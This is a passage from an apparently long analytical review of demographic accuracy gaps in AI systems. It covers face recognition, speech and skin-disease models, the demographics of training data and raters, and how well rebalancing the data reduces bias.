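In a 2019 report, NIST measured the accuracy of 189 face recognition algorithms for groups defined by sex, age, and race or country of birth. When the software compared two photographs, false match rates for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times as high as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. However, several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a similar, older finding that Western and Asian systems each tended to work better on faces from their own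 region. They included the Chinese system Face++ to see whether this was also true of gender classification, but their test portraits came from African and Nordic parliaments and so provided little evidence about East Asian faces.

The difference between developers is the best evidence about training data that outside audits have produced. NIST tested every algorithm on the same photographs, so bad lighting or wrong test labels can't easily explain why the group an algorithm serves worst depends on where its developer is based. Chinese developers probably train on more East Asian faces. That would fit the controlled experiments, in which accuracy for a group fell sharply when researchers removed it from the training set. But developers may also choose between versions of a model by testing them on local customers, and a developer's country is only a rough substitute for a demographic record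 of its training data.

NIST's web page *FRTE Demographics*, whose results were last updated in March 2025, describes how NIST currently tests algorithms that compare two photographs. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match. It then calculates the false match rate for each combination of five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, using pairs of people from the same group.

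NIST attributes missed matches mainly to poor photographs. For example, a camera may underexpose dark skin or point at the wrong angle because nobody adjusted it for a very tall person. False match rates differ between groups even in good photographs. NIST says one possible cause is too few training images of a group, but its tests don't check this.

More recent examples still show large gaps. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk given in June by a NIST scientist, reports that one algorithm's false match rate among men aged 20 to 35 was about 1 in 24,000 for men from one country and 1 in 1,550 for men from another. In another example from the talk, software compared each photograph with a whole database. The threshold was set for one false alarm in 500 searches, but about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women produced one.

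Search results need particular care because they depend on who is in the database. In an example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, the false alarm rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women, and about 19 times as high for West African women, as for Eastern European women. The database contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women.

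Suppose the software mostly confuses women from the same region, and each woman has a similar number of photographs in the database. A search for an East Asian woman then has 3.4 times as many chances of a false match as a search for an Eastern European woman, and a search for a West African woman has 0.4 times as many. Dividing by these figures reduces the East Asian rate from 200 to about 60 and raises the West African rate from 19 to about 50. On these assumptions, the algorithm is about equally bad at telling women apart within each group, and the tenfold difference in raw rates comes mostly from the database being searched rather than the training data.

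### Speech recognition and skin disease

Auditors can sometimes narrow down the cause of errors without access to the training data. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was proportionally just as large for identical phrases spoken by both groups, so differences in vocabulary or grammar can't explain it. The remaining candidate is the part of the software that links sounds to words, which the researchers suggested had been trained on too little speech from Black Americans.

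However, regional accents and recording conditions could explain some of the gap. The Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California, and the interviews came from different research projects. All five companies have since replaced those systems, so the exact figures are out of date. But *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists more recent evaluations that still found gaps by race, sex and dialect, including in large models such as Whisper.

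Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) went a step further and changed the training data. For *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, they built DDI, the collection of 656 skin images mentioned earlier, and used it to test three existing models. Biopsies had confirmed the diagnoses, and the researchers matched the light- and dark-skinned patients on other characteristics. The AUCs were:

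| Model | Skin types I–II | Skin types V–VI |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| A model trained on HAM10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Further training on DDI images closed the models' performance gap between light and dark skin. This is much stronger evidence that data can fix a gap than a test of a finished product could provide. It still doesn't establish that a shortage of dark-skin images in the original training data caused the gap, because the extra training also adapted the models to one hospital's cameras and mix of diseases. All three models had done far better in their developers' own tests, so they performed poorly on these images even for light-skinned patients. Dermatologists also did worse on images of dark skin, so part of the gap may be due to those images being harder to judge.

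### A test set built with consent

Many face datasets consist of photographs from the web. The people in them never agreed to take part, and annotators had to guess their ages and ethnicities. Sony AI tried to avoid both problems with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), described in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang et al., 2025). It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants gave informed consent, were paid and can withdraw their images. They stated their age, pronouns and ancestry, and the dataset also includes details of the camera and lighting.

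Those details let an auditor look for causes within a group. Some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and the researchers linked this to the greater variety of hairstyles among them. If they are right, collecting more pictures of women with the same few hairstyles would barely help, and counting the women in the training data would not reveal that some hairstyles were missing or rare. The benchmark also exposed stereotypes in models that answer questions about pictures, such as in their guesses about people's jobs.

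FHIBE is too small to test every combination of attributes. It has about 24 people per country on average, before any split by age or skin tone. It is also a test set, so it gives an auditor no direct evidence of what a company used for training.

### Systems whose training mix is known

If a gap in accuracy were a reliable sign of skewed data, the two should occur together in systems whose training mix is public. López and colleagues published both the training mix and the accuracy gaps for a wake-word detector, the small program that listens for the phrase that activates a voice assistant. Their detector, developed at the telecoms company Telefónica, listens for "OK Aura" spoken in Spanish.

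They report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines missed phrases and false alarms. Their scores run from 0.978 to 0.996, where 1 is perfect. The error counts in this table are the whole numbers that best reproduce those scores:

| Group | Training and validation recordings | Approximate errors in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 2,974 (58%) | 8 on 296 wake phrases |
| Women | 2,131 (42%) | 7 on 204 |
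| Aged 41–50 | More than ages 21–30 | 9 on 265 |
| Aged 21–30 | About 0.68 times as many as ages 41–50 | 1 on 115 |
| Central southern Spain | By far the most of any accent | 7 on 278 |
| Northern Spain | About 0.17 times as many as central southern | 3 on 70 |

(The paper formally defines its imbalance measure as a ratio of how often each group's recordings contain the wake phrase. But its value for sex, 0.717, is almost exactly the number of women's recordings divided by the number of men's, so the figures for age and accent are probably ratios of counts too.)

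For sex and accent, the group with less data did slightly worse, which fits the usual explanation. The result for age was the opposite, with people aged 21 to 30 scoring best and people aged 41 to 50 scoring worst, although the older group had supplied more recordings. López and colleagues correctly conclude that imbalance in the data occurs alongside gaps in performance, but for age the imbalance can't have caused the gap in any simple way.

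All these gaps are also too small to explain with confidence. If the ten errors in the two age bands had fallen at random, the younger band would have had one or none of them about one time in seven. The test included only 47 speakers, so one person with a cold or a poor microphone could have caused several errors.

Changing the training method reversed the gap by sex, even with the same speakers in the data. When the researchers hid random bands of sound frequencies during training, the scores corresponded to about ten errors for men and six for women. The paper reports this as a 40% reduction in the disparity, but it could just as easily be noise. The paper also reports an 84% reduction for age, but its scores for each age band imply about 60%.

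The commercial skin-cancer network from the previous section, which was trained mostly on data from men, is a clearer counterexample. Raumanns and colleagues report that Sies and colleagues (2022) tested it on a set balanced by sex and found no statistically significant difference between men and women. Someone who knew only the makeup of the training data would probably have predicted a gap.

A system may work less well for one sex even when a test finds no significant difference. Suppose a test includes 100 melanomas from each sex, and a model detects 90 of those in men and 84 of those in women. The difference isn't statistically significant, but if those rates held in use, the model would miss the cancer in six more of every hundred women with melanoma than of every hundred men. The result for the marketed system does show that training data skewed towards men doesn't always produce a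 gap large enough for a test to detect.

A model trained on balanced data can also perform unequally across groups. Raumanns and colleagues cite Klingenberg and colleagues (2023), who found that a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans performed markedly better for women than for men after training on equal numbers of both. An auditor who found that gap in a finished product and attributed it to a shortage of men in the training data would have told the developer to collect data it already had.

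### Other causes, and what would separate them

Photograph quality is the best-documented alternative to skewed training data as an explanation for errors. Poor lighting mostly causes misses, while Grother shows that very low resolution can make software give two different people a high similarity score. A group photographed with worse cameras could therefore suffer more errors of both kinds. An auditor can test for this by photographing the same people with several cameras, or by comparing groups photographed with the same camera and lighting. This requires test records that include the equipment and settings, as FHIBE's do.

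Some groups are harder to recognise because their appearance changes. Grother reports that NIST tested an algorithm from the company Clearview AI on a database of 1.6 million people, balanced by sex and age. The software failed to recognise 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males from photographs taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Among adults, however, men were easier to recognise than women. Teenagers' faces change quickly, but this can't be the only reason for the errors, because some algorithms did much better than others. Developers may also have few pairs of photographs taken ten years apart. To distinguish these explanations, an auditor would need to know how many such pairs each developer used.

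In medicine, differences in disease rates can look like differences in accuracy. Suppose a skin model detects 90% of cancers and clears 90% of harmless lesions in every group. If 10% of one group's lesions are cancers, half of the model's alarms for that group will be correct. If only 2% of another group's lesions are cancers, about 15% of its alarms will be correct. An audit that reported only the share of correct alarms would find a large gap, even though the model has the same error rates for both groups. Reporting the number of cancers and harmless lesions in each group, along with the errors for each, would show that the gap comes from the difference in disease rates.

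Wrong labels in the test set can create a gap in the same way. Suppose a model misses 10% of real cancers in every group, but a tenth of the lesions labeled as cancer in dark skin are harmless ones that a doctor misdiagnosed. If the model correctly classifies those as harmless, auditors count them as misses, and the apparent miss rate for dark skin rises to 19%. Auditors therefore need to know how each label was made, including whether biopsies were equally common in every group. They need the same information about the training labels.

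An auditor needs the model's scores to check whether a gap between groups comes from the decision threshold, as in the chest X-ray models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested. The auditor also needs to know who was in the data used to set the threshold, because that data may have been skewed.

The way people use a system can matter more than its training data. Police often set face recognition to return a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores. If the person they want is not in the database, the search returns only innocent people, and an officer has to reject them all. Grother discusses Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks, two Americans whom police wrongly arrested after such searches. To trace such an arrest to training data, an investigator would first need the search settings, the full list of candidates with their scores, and a record of how the officer chose among them.

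Once an auditor has ruled out these causes, a table of the training data by subgroup and label becomes much more informative. It should cover every stage of training, since a company may have trained a model on a skewed dataset first and a balanced one later. Such a table could quickly refute some explanations. For example, if Face++ had trained on as many darker women as darker men, a shortage of darker women relative to darker men could not have caused its errors.

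To confirm that the demographic mix of the training data caused a gap between groups, someone still has to change the mix and retrain the model. An outside auditor could specify the mixes and supply a secret test set, and the developer could do the training and return only the scores, without handing over any photographs or recordings. Retraining the largest models several times would cost too much, but a wake-word detector with 145,600 parameters, like the one for "OK Aura", is small enough to retrain dozens of times.

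## What can be recorded for models trained on text and images from the web?

The makers of the "OK Aura" detector could count their speakers by sex, age and accent because they knew who had made each recording. Developers of chatbots and image generators lack this information for most of their training data. They start with billions of pages and pictures copied from the web by software, often from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly publishes copies of web pages.

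### Authors, subjects and raters

It is also unclear whose demographics to count. Suppose a charity in London publishes a photograph of a nurse in Nairobi, with a caption by one of its staff, and a company later pays someone in Manila to judge a model's description of the picture. The nurse is the subject, the staff member is the author, and the person in Manila is a rater. The right group to count depends on the problem being investigated. Authors matter most if a model performs poorly on a dialect, subjects if an image generator draws only male doctors, and raters if a chatbot applies an unusual standard of politeness.

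*Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) answers the datasheet questions of Gebru and colleagues for a large public text collection. The research group EleutherAI assembled the Pile to train language models. It contains 211 million documents from 22 sources, including web pages, medical papers, court opinions, film subtitles and employee emails from the energy company Enron.

One question is whether the dataset identifies any subpopulations, for example by age or gender, and how they are distributed. For 11 of the 22 sources, Biderman and colleagues begin their answer with "We do not know". For eight more, they confirm only that some documents discuss race, gender, religion and similar subjects, which doesn't show who wrote them. They give no counts for any source and say they have "no idea" how representative any of the sources is.

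These answers are honest, and for scraped web pages they probably could not have been much better. But EleutherAI also discarded some useful information. The original minutes of the European Parliament mark each speech with the speaker's name, language and identification number, and the Pile keeps only the name. Counting the speakers by sex or country would have been far easier before EleutherAI removed the other details.

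### Clues to who wrote a text

Some website creators describe themselves on their sites. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million English-language websites that have an "about" page and used software to extract details of their creators. Three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations, for which age and sex cannot be recorded. Of the 2.6 million sites by individuals, 78% named at least one occupation or other role, such as "photographer" or "mother". The software found a country for 63% of all the sites, whereas national web address endings such as .uk would have identified a country for only 10%. In a hand-checked sample of pages with a country, 79% of the sites came from the country that the page mentioned most often.

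Lucy and colleagues left out race and gender because few people state them on their "about" pages, and the researchers would have had to use software to guess them. So even this unusually detailed record of web authors lacks both attributes used in the joint table for the invented skin dataset. People who write an "about" page may also differ from those who only post in forums.

Dialect is another clue. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public text collections for African American Language, a variety of English that many but not all Black Americans use, as do some other people. They used a classifier that earlier researchers had built from Twitter posts. It flagged between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents, with the highest share in a lightly filtered collection, but only 0.0009% in a set limited to educational pages.

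Deas and colleagues conclude that the dialect is badly underrepresented compared with the US population. The figures don't measure the share of Black authors, though, since many of them write online in mainstream English. The classifier also makes many mistakes. Three native speakers of the dialect checked samples of the texts it had flagged in C4, a widely used collection of web pages:

| Probability from the classifier | Texts in C4 | Share in which native speakers found the dialect |
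|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 922 | 30.9% |
| Over 90% | 120 | 23.0% |

The classifier was least accurate where it assigned the highest probabilities. Many of the flagged texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. When each probability band is weighted by its size, about 42% of these 60,000 texts contained the dialect. The native speakers also judged that about half of the texts with dialect features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were social media posts by companies imitating the dialect. If both shares held for all the flagged texts, only about a fifth would be dialect written by native speakers, though a reader of the count would assume they all were.

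### Counting the people in pictures

The easiest way to count the people pictured is to search captions for names, pronouns and identity words. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, tried this on 12.8 million captioned pictures, but had to drop "white" and "black" because the words mostly described clothes. Searching for pronouns misses anyone whose caption doesn't include one, as in "nurse at work".

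Image-recognition software finds many more people. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used it to label everyone it could find in a public set of about 400 million captioned pictures. LAION, the organisation behind the set, distributes only links to the pictures, and about 9% of the links no longer worked when the researchers downloaded their copy in September 2022. A count of the people in such a dataset therefore applies only to the copy downloaded on a particular date.

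First, software drew a box around every person it detected, 277 million in all. The researchers dropped boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because below that size software's gender labels no longer reliably matched people's, which left 200 million. Three AI models then labelled a sample by apparent gender and by apparent race or ethnicity. The researchers trained a classifier for each attribute on the cases where the models gave the same label, and used it to label the rest.

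About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. The rest are unclear or mixed. About 28% show people who appear white, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. Each appearance is counted separately, so one film star may account for thousands of boxes.

The race classifier was right for 87% of its test images, but three models had already agreed on those images, so they were easier than most. A better check used 648 images that two people labelled independently. Girrbach and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.64 against the two people, who scored 0.65 against each other. Better software could hardly improve on that, because people disagree about what race a stranger appears to be.

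The classifier returned "unclear" for race for more than half of the boxes. If all of those people were white, the white share would be nearly 80% instead of 28%. If a picture contains no visible sign of someone's race, "unclear" is a fair description of the training material, because a model can't learn much about race from that picture either. But so many "unclear" labels would leave a serious gap in a claim about who is on the web.

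With labels for individuals, the researchers could also look for association skew. They compared the people in images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words with the people in the dataset as a whole. The share of men in those images was 57% higher than expected. The share of people who appeared Middle Eastern was three times as high as expected, and the share who appeared Black was 51% higher, while the shares who appeared white and East Asian were each 22% lower. The method doesn't distinguish suspects from victims or police officers, but a model that learns from the captions may not distinguish them well either.

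### What filters remove

Developers rarely train on everything they collect. They filter out spam, other languages and text they consider poor. A common kind of "quality" filter scores each page by how closely it resembles a reference collection such as Wikipedia. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Gururangan and colleagues in which filters of this kind favoured text from high school newspapers in wealthy, educated, urban areas.

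Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters on their websites. One imitated the filter used on the training data for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages with this filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages, while keeping only the highest-scoring tenth kept 38% of news correspondents' pages. On the five quality filters that scored pages, those by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, but the relationship was weak. A site's topic generally mattered more to these filters than its region. Filters also favoured individuals over organisations, although the researchers had expected the reverse because organisations have professional editors.

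Filters that check whether a page is in English had a stronger geographical effect. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, although every page had already passed an initial test for English. Some of the rejected pages were bilingual, and others were in English but full of local names. Pages associated with Asia still scored lowest on all four language filters after the researchers controlled for topic and length.

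C4's makers removed every page containing a word from a list of banned terms, which allows a simple comparison of the data before and after filtering. According to the counts Deas and colleagues report, the filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those the dialect classifier had flagged. They also tested 16 newer filters on another collection, and 13 were more likely to remove flagged texts than texts in mainstream English.

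That second result is weaker than it looks because the researchers used texts to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 80%, and in C4 only about 30% of such texts contained the dialect. If the other collection is similar, the filters may have been correctly removing spam in the form of lists of rappers' names. Keeping more of the flagged text might not help speakers of the dialect, either. Even after the banned-word filter, the annotators judged that 24.5% of the dialect texts reinforced stereotypes.

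Developers often filter pictures with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture and a caption match. Hong and colleagues kept the best-matching 30% of their collection, as the makers of a well-known dataset had done. They used Amazon's face-analysis software on about 11,000 pictures that each showed one face. There were 42% more male than female faces before filtering and 64% more afterwards. With a second labelling method, which assigned a gender in about half of these pictures, the figures were 26% and 39%. The filter increased the imbalance by both measures, though its measured size differed.

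The pattern was different for race. Among the groups assigned by the second method, pictures of Black people passed the filter most often, followed by those of white people and then Asian people. Language had a larger effect than either attribute. English captions made up 35.5% of the collection and 48% of them passed, so their share rose to about 57% after filtering.

### From the data into the model

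Girrbach and colleagues used their labels to test whether associations in the data reappear in models. They took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and calculated the share of women in the pictures whose captions contained each word. They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M matched each word with pictures of women rather than men. They also used two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw 100 people for each word, and counted the women.

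The share of women in the data predicted between 57% and 71% of the variation in gender bias between words in CLIP, depending on which test pictures the researchers used, and about 64% in Stable Diffusion. The paper summarises this as 60–70% of the models' gender bias. That figure measures how well the data predict which words lean towards men or women, not how much bias would vanish if the data were balanced. It could be 100% even if a model exaggerated every imbalance. For example, if three words had 40%, 50% and 60% women in the data and 20%, 50% and 80% in the generated pictures, the prediction would be perfect, but the imbalance in the pictures would be three times as large.

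The researchers also compared existing models rather than training their own. Stable Diffusion was trained on a larger LAION collection that they only assumed to be similar. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired these words with people who weren't white. Still, a correlation this strong across thousands of words would be hard to explain if the data had no influence.

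For *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP-type models, most of them on a billion captioned images. For some models, they first removed about 10% of the examples so that, in the remaining data, men and women appeared equally often and neither was linked to particular occupations. In another version, they also removed the links between gender and objects such as computers and briefcases, in case a model associated pilots with men because it associated both with machines.

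Balancing reduced two kinds of bias. The first was a general preference for "man" over "woman" as a label for pictures that gave no evidence of either. It depended mainly on the last data used in training, so switching to balanced data for the final 10% largely corrected it. Breaking the links with objects reduced it further. The second was the association between gender and occupations, which fell only in proportion to how much of the training used balanced data. Breaking the links with objects made this association worse. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest that this happened because the extra requirements interfered with the original ones when the software couldn't meet them all.

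A good deal of the second bias remained. In a later test with a newer design and ten billion examples, the researchers showed each model a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and asked which was, say, the nurse. This table gives the gap between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation with the largest gap:

| Source of test pictures | Ordinary data | Balanced data |
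|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

The model chose one sex about 69% of the time on the FairFace pictures before balancing and 65% after. Software had inferred the genders and occupations in the training data, so errors in those labels may have left some associations in place. Words and objects that nobody listed could have preserved others.

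Balancing also affected accuracy. In the main experiments, models became better at classifying pictures but worse at matching pictures with captions. The researchers traced this to the removal of pictures of people, which are rare in the usual classification tests but common in the matching tests. With the newer design and better-filtered data, the balanced model did slightly better on both kinds of test. The models could tell men from women as well as before.

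### The people who rate answers

After a chatbot has learned from web text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. The demographics of these raters are the easiest to record, because whoever recruits and pays them can ask.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) shows what a demographic record can contain. In late 2023, the researchers asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. Participants stated their age, gender, education and other details, described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and could decline any question. Every rating links to an anonymised profile, so anyone can build the joint distribution. The group is still skewed, because all the participants were English-speaking online workers and about 40% came from two samples matched to the British and American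 censuses. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up, notes that few datasets offer comparable detail.

Different groups preferred different models. One model rose seven places in the ranking when only African participants were included, and another fell seven places when only Asian participants were. But rankings from samples of 100 people varied a lot by chance, so single shifts like these are weak evidence.

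Kirk and colleagues also used the American sample to simulate 100 people choosing one model for everybody. When only men chose, the model tended to suit other people less well. When only white people chose, the model suited the population as a whole better than one chosen by a representative 100, but it suited non-white people worse. Even the most popular model was the favourite in only 45% of the conversations in which it appeared, usually alongside three others.

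PRISM shows that preferences differ, but it does not show that raters change a model's behaviour. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether raters have that effect. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to questions related to gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. The researchers then gave seven small models further training on the ratings of one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from each of the two groups being compared.

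Answers from models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than answers from models trained on men's. Scores for emotional awareness were 4.9 points higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher after training on white participants' ratings than on Black participants'. These effects are statistically significant but small. Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, scored the answers. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but they may reflect one group's idea of emotional awareness more than another's.

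How developers combined ratings mattered more than who gave them. Training on every individual rating lowered toxicity by 24.2 points compared with no further training, while training on only the majority's view of each answer lowered it by 15.8. Averaging the ratings lowered it by 22.9 points, almost as much as keeping them all, so the larger number of training examples is probably not the main reason for the gap. Ali and colleagues think majority votes discard useful minority opinions. People within each group also disagreed widely, so a table of raters' demographics gives only a rough idea of what they taught a model. A record of ratings should include how its makers dealt with disagreement.

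Some developers save money by using AI models as raters. Telling such a model to answer as a member of a demographic group doesn't reliably reproduce that group's ratings. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), adding a demographic profile shifted a model's ratings, but its politeness ratings moved in the same direction as the group's own for only 5 of 11 profiles. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that similar instructions had almost no significant effect on the models that score answers during training. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), an AI rater's safety scores for images correlated only weakly with those of the groups it was meant to imitate (0.21 to 0.25, where 1 means the same ranking). A record should therefore list AI raters as AI, whatever profile their instructions contained.

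### What companies keep private

Outsiders can't make any of these counts if a company keeps its data private. Deas and colleagues could not examine the text used to train GPT-4o or Llama 3, two older models from OpenAI and Meta, so they studied public collections, including some that imitate commercial ones. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a review from May 2026, still describes the origins of such training text as often opaque. The European summary of training content doesn't supply demographic counts either, since its template has no place for them.

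A company could publish much of this without releasing any data. For scraped pictures, it could label a random sample before and after each filter and report each group's share in both samples, along with the share marked "unclear" and the results of a human check. If both samples are labelled the same way, the comparison between them is more reliable than either count alone, as long as the labelling errors aren't concentrated in the pictures the filter removes. The same method would work for the language and country of web pages.

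The company or its contractor could ask raters directly and publish a joint table of their age, sex, ethnicity and country. They should also report how many ratings each group supplied, since a few people may supply most of them. For a small team, the table would need ranges such as "under 10", like the record for the invented skin dataset.

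## When does rebalancing the data help, and when does it not?

Rebalancing changes how much each subgroup contributes to a model's training. It can help when a group has too few examples, or when a misleading association between group and label causes the errors. It does not correct wrong labels or help when one group's cases are harder to judge. Every form of rebalancing also has drawbacks.

Among the 8,000 people with a known skin tone in the invented skin dataset, 720 lighter-skinned but only 16 darker-skinned people have the cancer label. A developer could try any of these remedies:

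| Remedy | What the developer would do here | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping | Keep 16 people from each of the four combinations of skin tone and label | Loses 7,936 of the 8,000 people |
| Repeating | Use each cancer in darker skin 45 times | The model may memorise those 16 photographs |
| Reweighting | Count a mistake on each of those cancers as 45 mistakes | Much the same as repeating |
| Synthesising | Generate 704 artificial photographs of cancer in darker skin | Artificial images may differ from real ones |
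| Collecting | Find 704 more darker-skinned patients with cancer | Slow and expensive, and new hospitals may have different patients |
| Changing the training method | Keep the skewed data but penalise gaps between groups | Often lowers accuracy |

Only collecting more images adds new examples of real cancers in darker skin. Dropping, repeating or reweighting existing images still relies on the same 16 photographs, and so does using an image generator with no other examples to learn from.

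Making all four combinations equal in size also changes how common cancer appears. Cancer patients are 9.2% of the original 8,000 people but half of the balanced set. A model trained on the balanced set would score a lesion with a real 10% chance of being cancer at about 52%. The developer would have to convert the scores back before a clinic could read them as probabilities.

### Dropping, repeating and reweighting

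Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested the cheapest remedies on four datasets with strong association skew. One was CelebA, the celebrity photographs described earlier, in which the training set has 22,880 blond women but only 1,387 blond men. Another contained online comments, labelled toxic or not, some of which mention an identity such as Black or Muslim. In a third, the model had to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" made a contradiction more likely. (The fourth contained photographs of birds.)

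They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the combination of label and attribute it handles worst. They drew from small groups more often, so examples from those groups were repeated. They also tested group DRO, a more complex training method that keeps shifting weight towards the groups with the highest current error.

| Training | CelebA | Online comments | Sentence pairs | Minutes per pass through the data |
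|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7% | 61.3% | 67.6% | 39 |
| Dropping | 85.6% | 71.8% | 68.9% | 5 |
| Repeating | 84.3% | 72.0% | 69.6% | 33 |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 69.9% | 78.0% | 39 |

(The times are averages over all four datasets.)

Dropping photographs left only 5,548 of CelebA's 162,770, or 3.4%, but still raised worst-group accuracy by about six points. Results varied by two to four points between runs, so the ranking of the remedies on CelebA is uncertain, but the ten-point gain on the comments is clear.

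The sentence pairs were an exception. Only about 7% of them contain one of the negation words, so a model can't use that clue for most pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that removing the false clue helped the model, but losing most of the data cancelled out the gain.

Dropping data also requires knowing who belongs to which group, because random dropping can easily remove most of a small group. When the researchers balanced only the labels and ignored the groups, average worst-group accuracy over the four datasets was 69.6%, compared with 73.5% for ordinary training.

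Repeating has a different weakness. Sagawa and colleagues found that extra weight stops helping once a model has memorised the training examples. Idrissi and colleagues prevented this by stopping training early and penalising large internal values. Without those precautions, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with repeating and by only 1.5 points with dropping.

A newer test is less favourable to rebalancing. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared 13 remedies for bias with carefully tuned ordinary training on seven image datasets. Resampling, which evens out the groups by changing how often training uses each example, improved results for both groups on two datasets and worsened them for both on two others. On another two, it helped the better-served group and harmed the worse-served one. On the last,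 it helped the worse-served group and harmed the better-served one. Most changes were smaller than one percentage point.

One of the two successes was on a set of bird photographs built to contain a false clue, the background. Tan, Hu and Zhang suspect that such clues are easier to remove than gaps between groups of people, which would explain why Idrissi and colleagues got better results on datasets with strong false clues.

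The most reliable remedy in the newer test did not take demographics into account. It randomly altered the training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, and left neither group worse off on any dataset. But according to the paper's figures, the gap between groups grew slightly on five of the seven datasets, because the better-served group gained more. These results are a good reason to use the method, but not as a way to close gaps.

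A developer who rebalances a dataset does not need to make the groups exactly equal in size. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reports that many unequal mixes match or beat the fully balanced one on test accuracy. Gwilliam and colleagues found something similar for faces.

### Collecting more data

Real data added to correct a skewed dataset often comes from a different source. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one US hospital and tested them on 400 others from the same hospital. They then added 1,000 patients from another hospital to the training data and measured what changed, using 12 hospitals in all.

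For Black patients, the best choice of second hospital raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points on average. The median choice raised it by 0.6 points, and the worst lowered it by 4.1 points. Choosing the hospital with the highest share of Black patients, the largest number of Black patients, or the most similar Black patients did not reliably help.

The best predictor was whether the added data brought the model's predictions closer to the subgroup's actual rate of the outcome. If 10% of a subgroup die and the model predicts death for 25%, at least 15% of its predictions for them must be wrong. Adding patients from a hospital with a very different death rate can move the predictions further from the actual rate. This measure is of limited use for choosing data, because the developer has to train a model with each candidate hospital's data to calculate the mismatch, and could then measure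 accuracy directly.

Tan, Shen and Chen also adjusted the models' scores after training, so that about 20% of people with a score of 20% would have the outcome. They recommend combining this adjustment with a good choice of data, and report that the combination improves the worst cases too. In their table, however, the worst case improves only for white patients. With the adjustment, the worst choice of hospital lowered accuracy by 5.9 points instead of 4.1 for Black patients, and by 13.0 instead of 3.4 for patients recorded as "Other". The adjustment used only 200 patients, so it may have included very few from the smaller groups.

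Chance probably explains some of this spread. A subgroup that makes up 5% of a hospital's patients has about 20 of the 400 patients in a test, so a single patient changes its accuracy by five percentage points. The study is still good evidence against assuming that any extra records from a group will help that group. Rolf and colleagues make a similar assumption in their scaling formula, which treats every record from a group as equally useful.

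### Synthetic examples

Software can generate images of subgroups that are underrepresented in a dataset. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) tests adding 40,000 artificial scans, balanced by sex and age, to different amounts of real data. On its scoring scale, 0 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

Training on artificial images together with 40,000 real ones gave a score of 0.31 for the worst of ten sex-and-age subgroups, compared with 0.17 for skewed real data alone and 0.20 for balanced real data alone. The average score also rose to 0.85, compared with 0.78 and 0.73. When only 500 real images were available, adding the same artificial images made the results worse, because their differences from real scans outweighed what the model could learn from so few real images.

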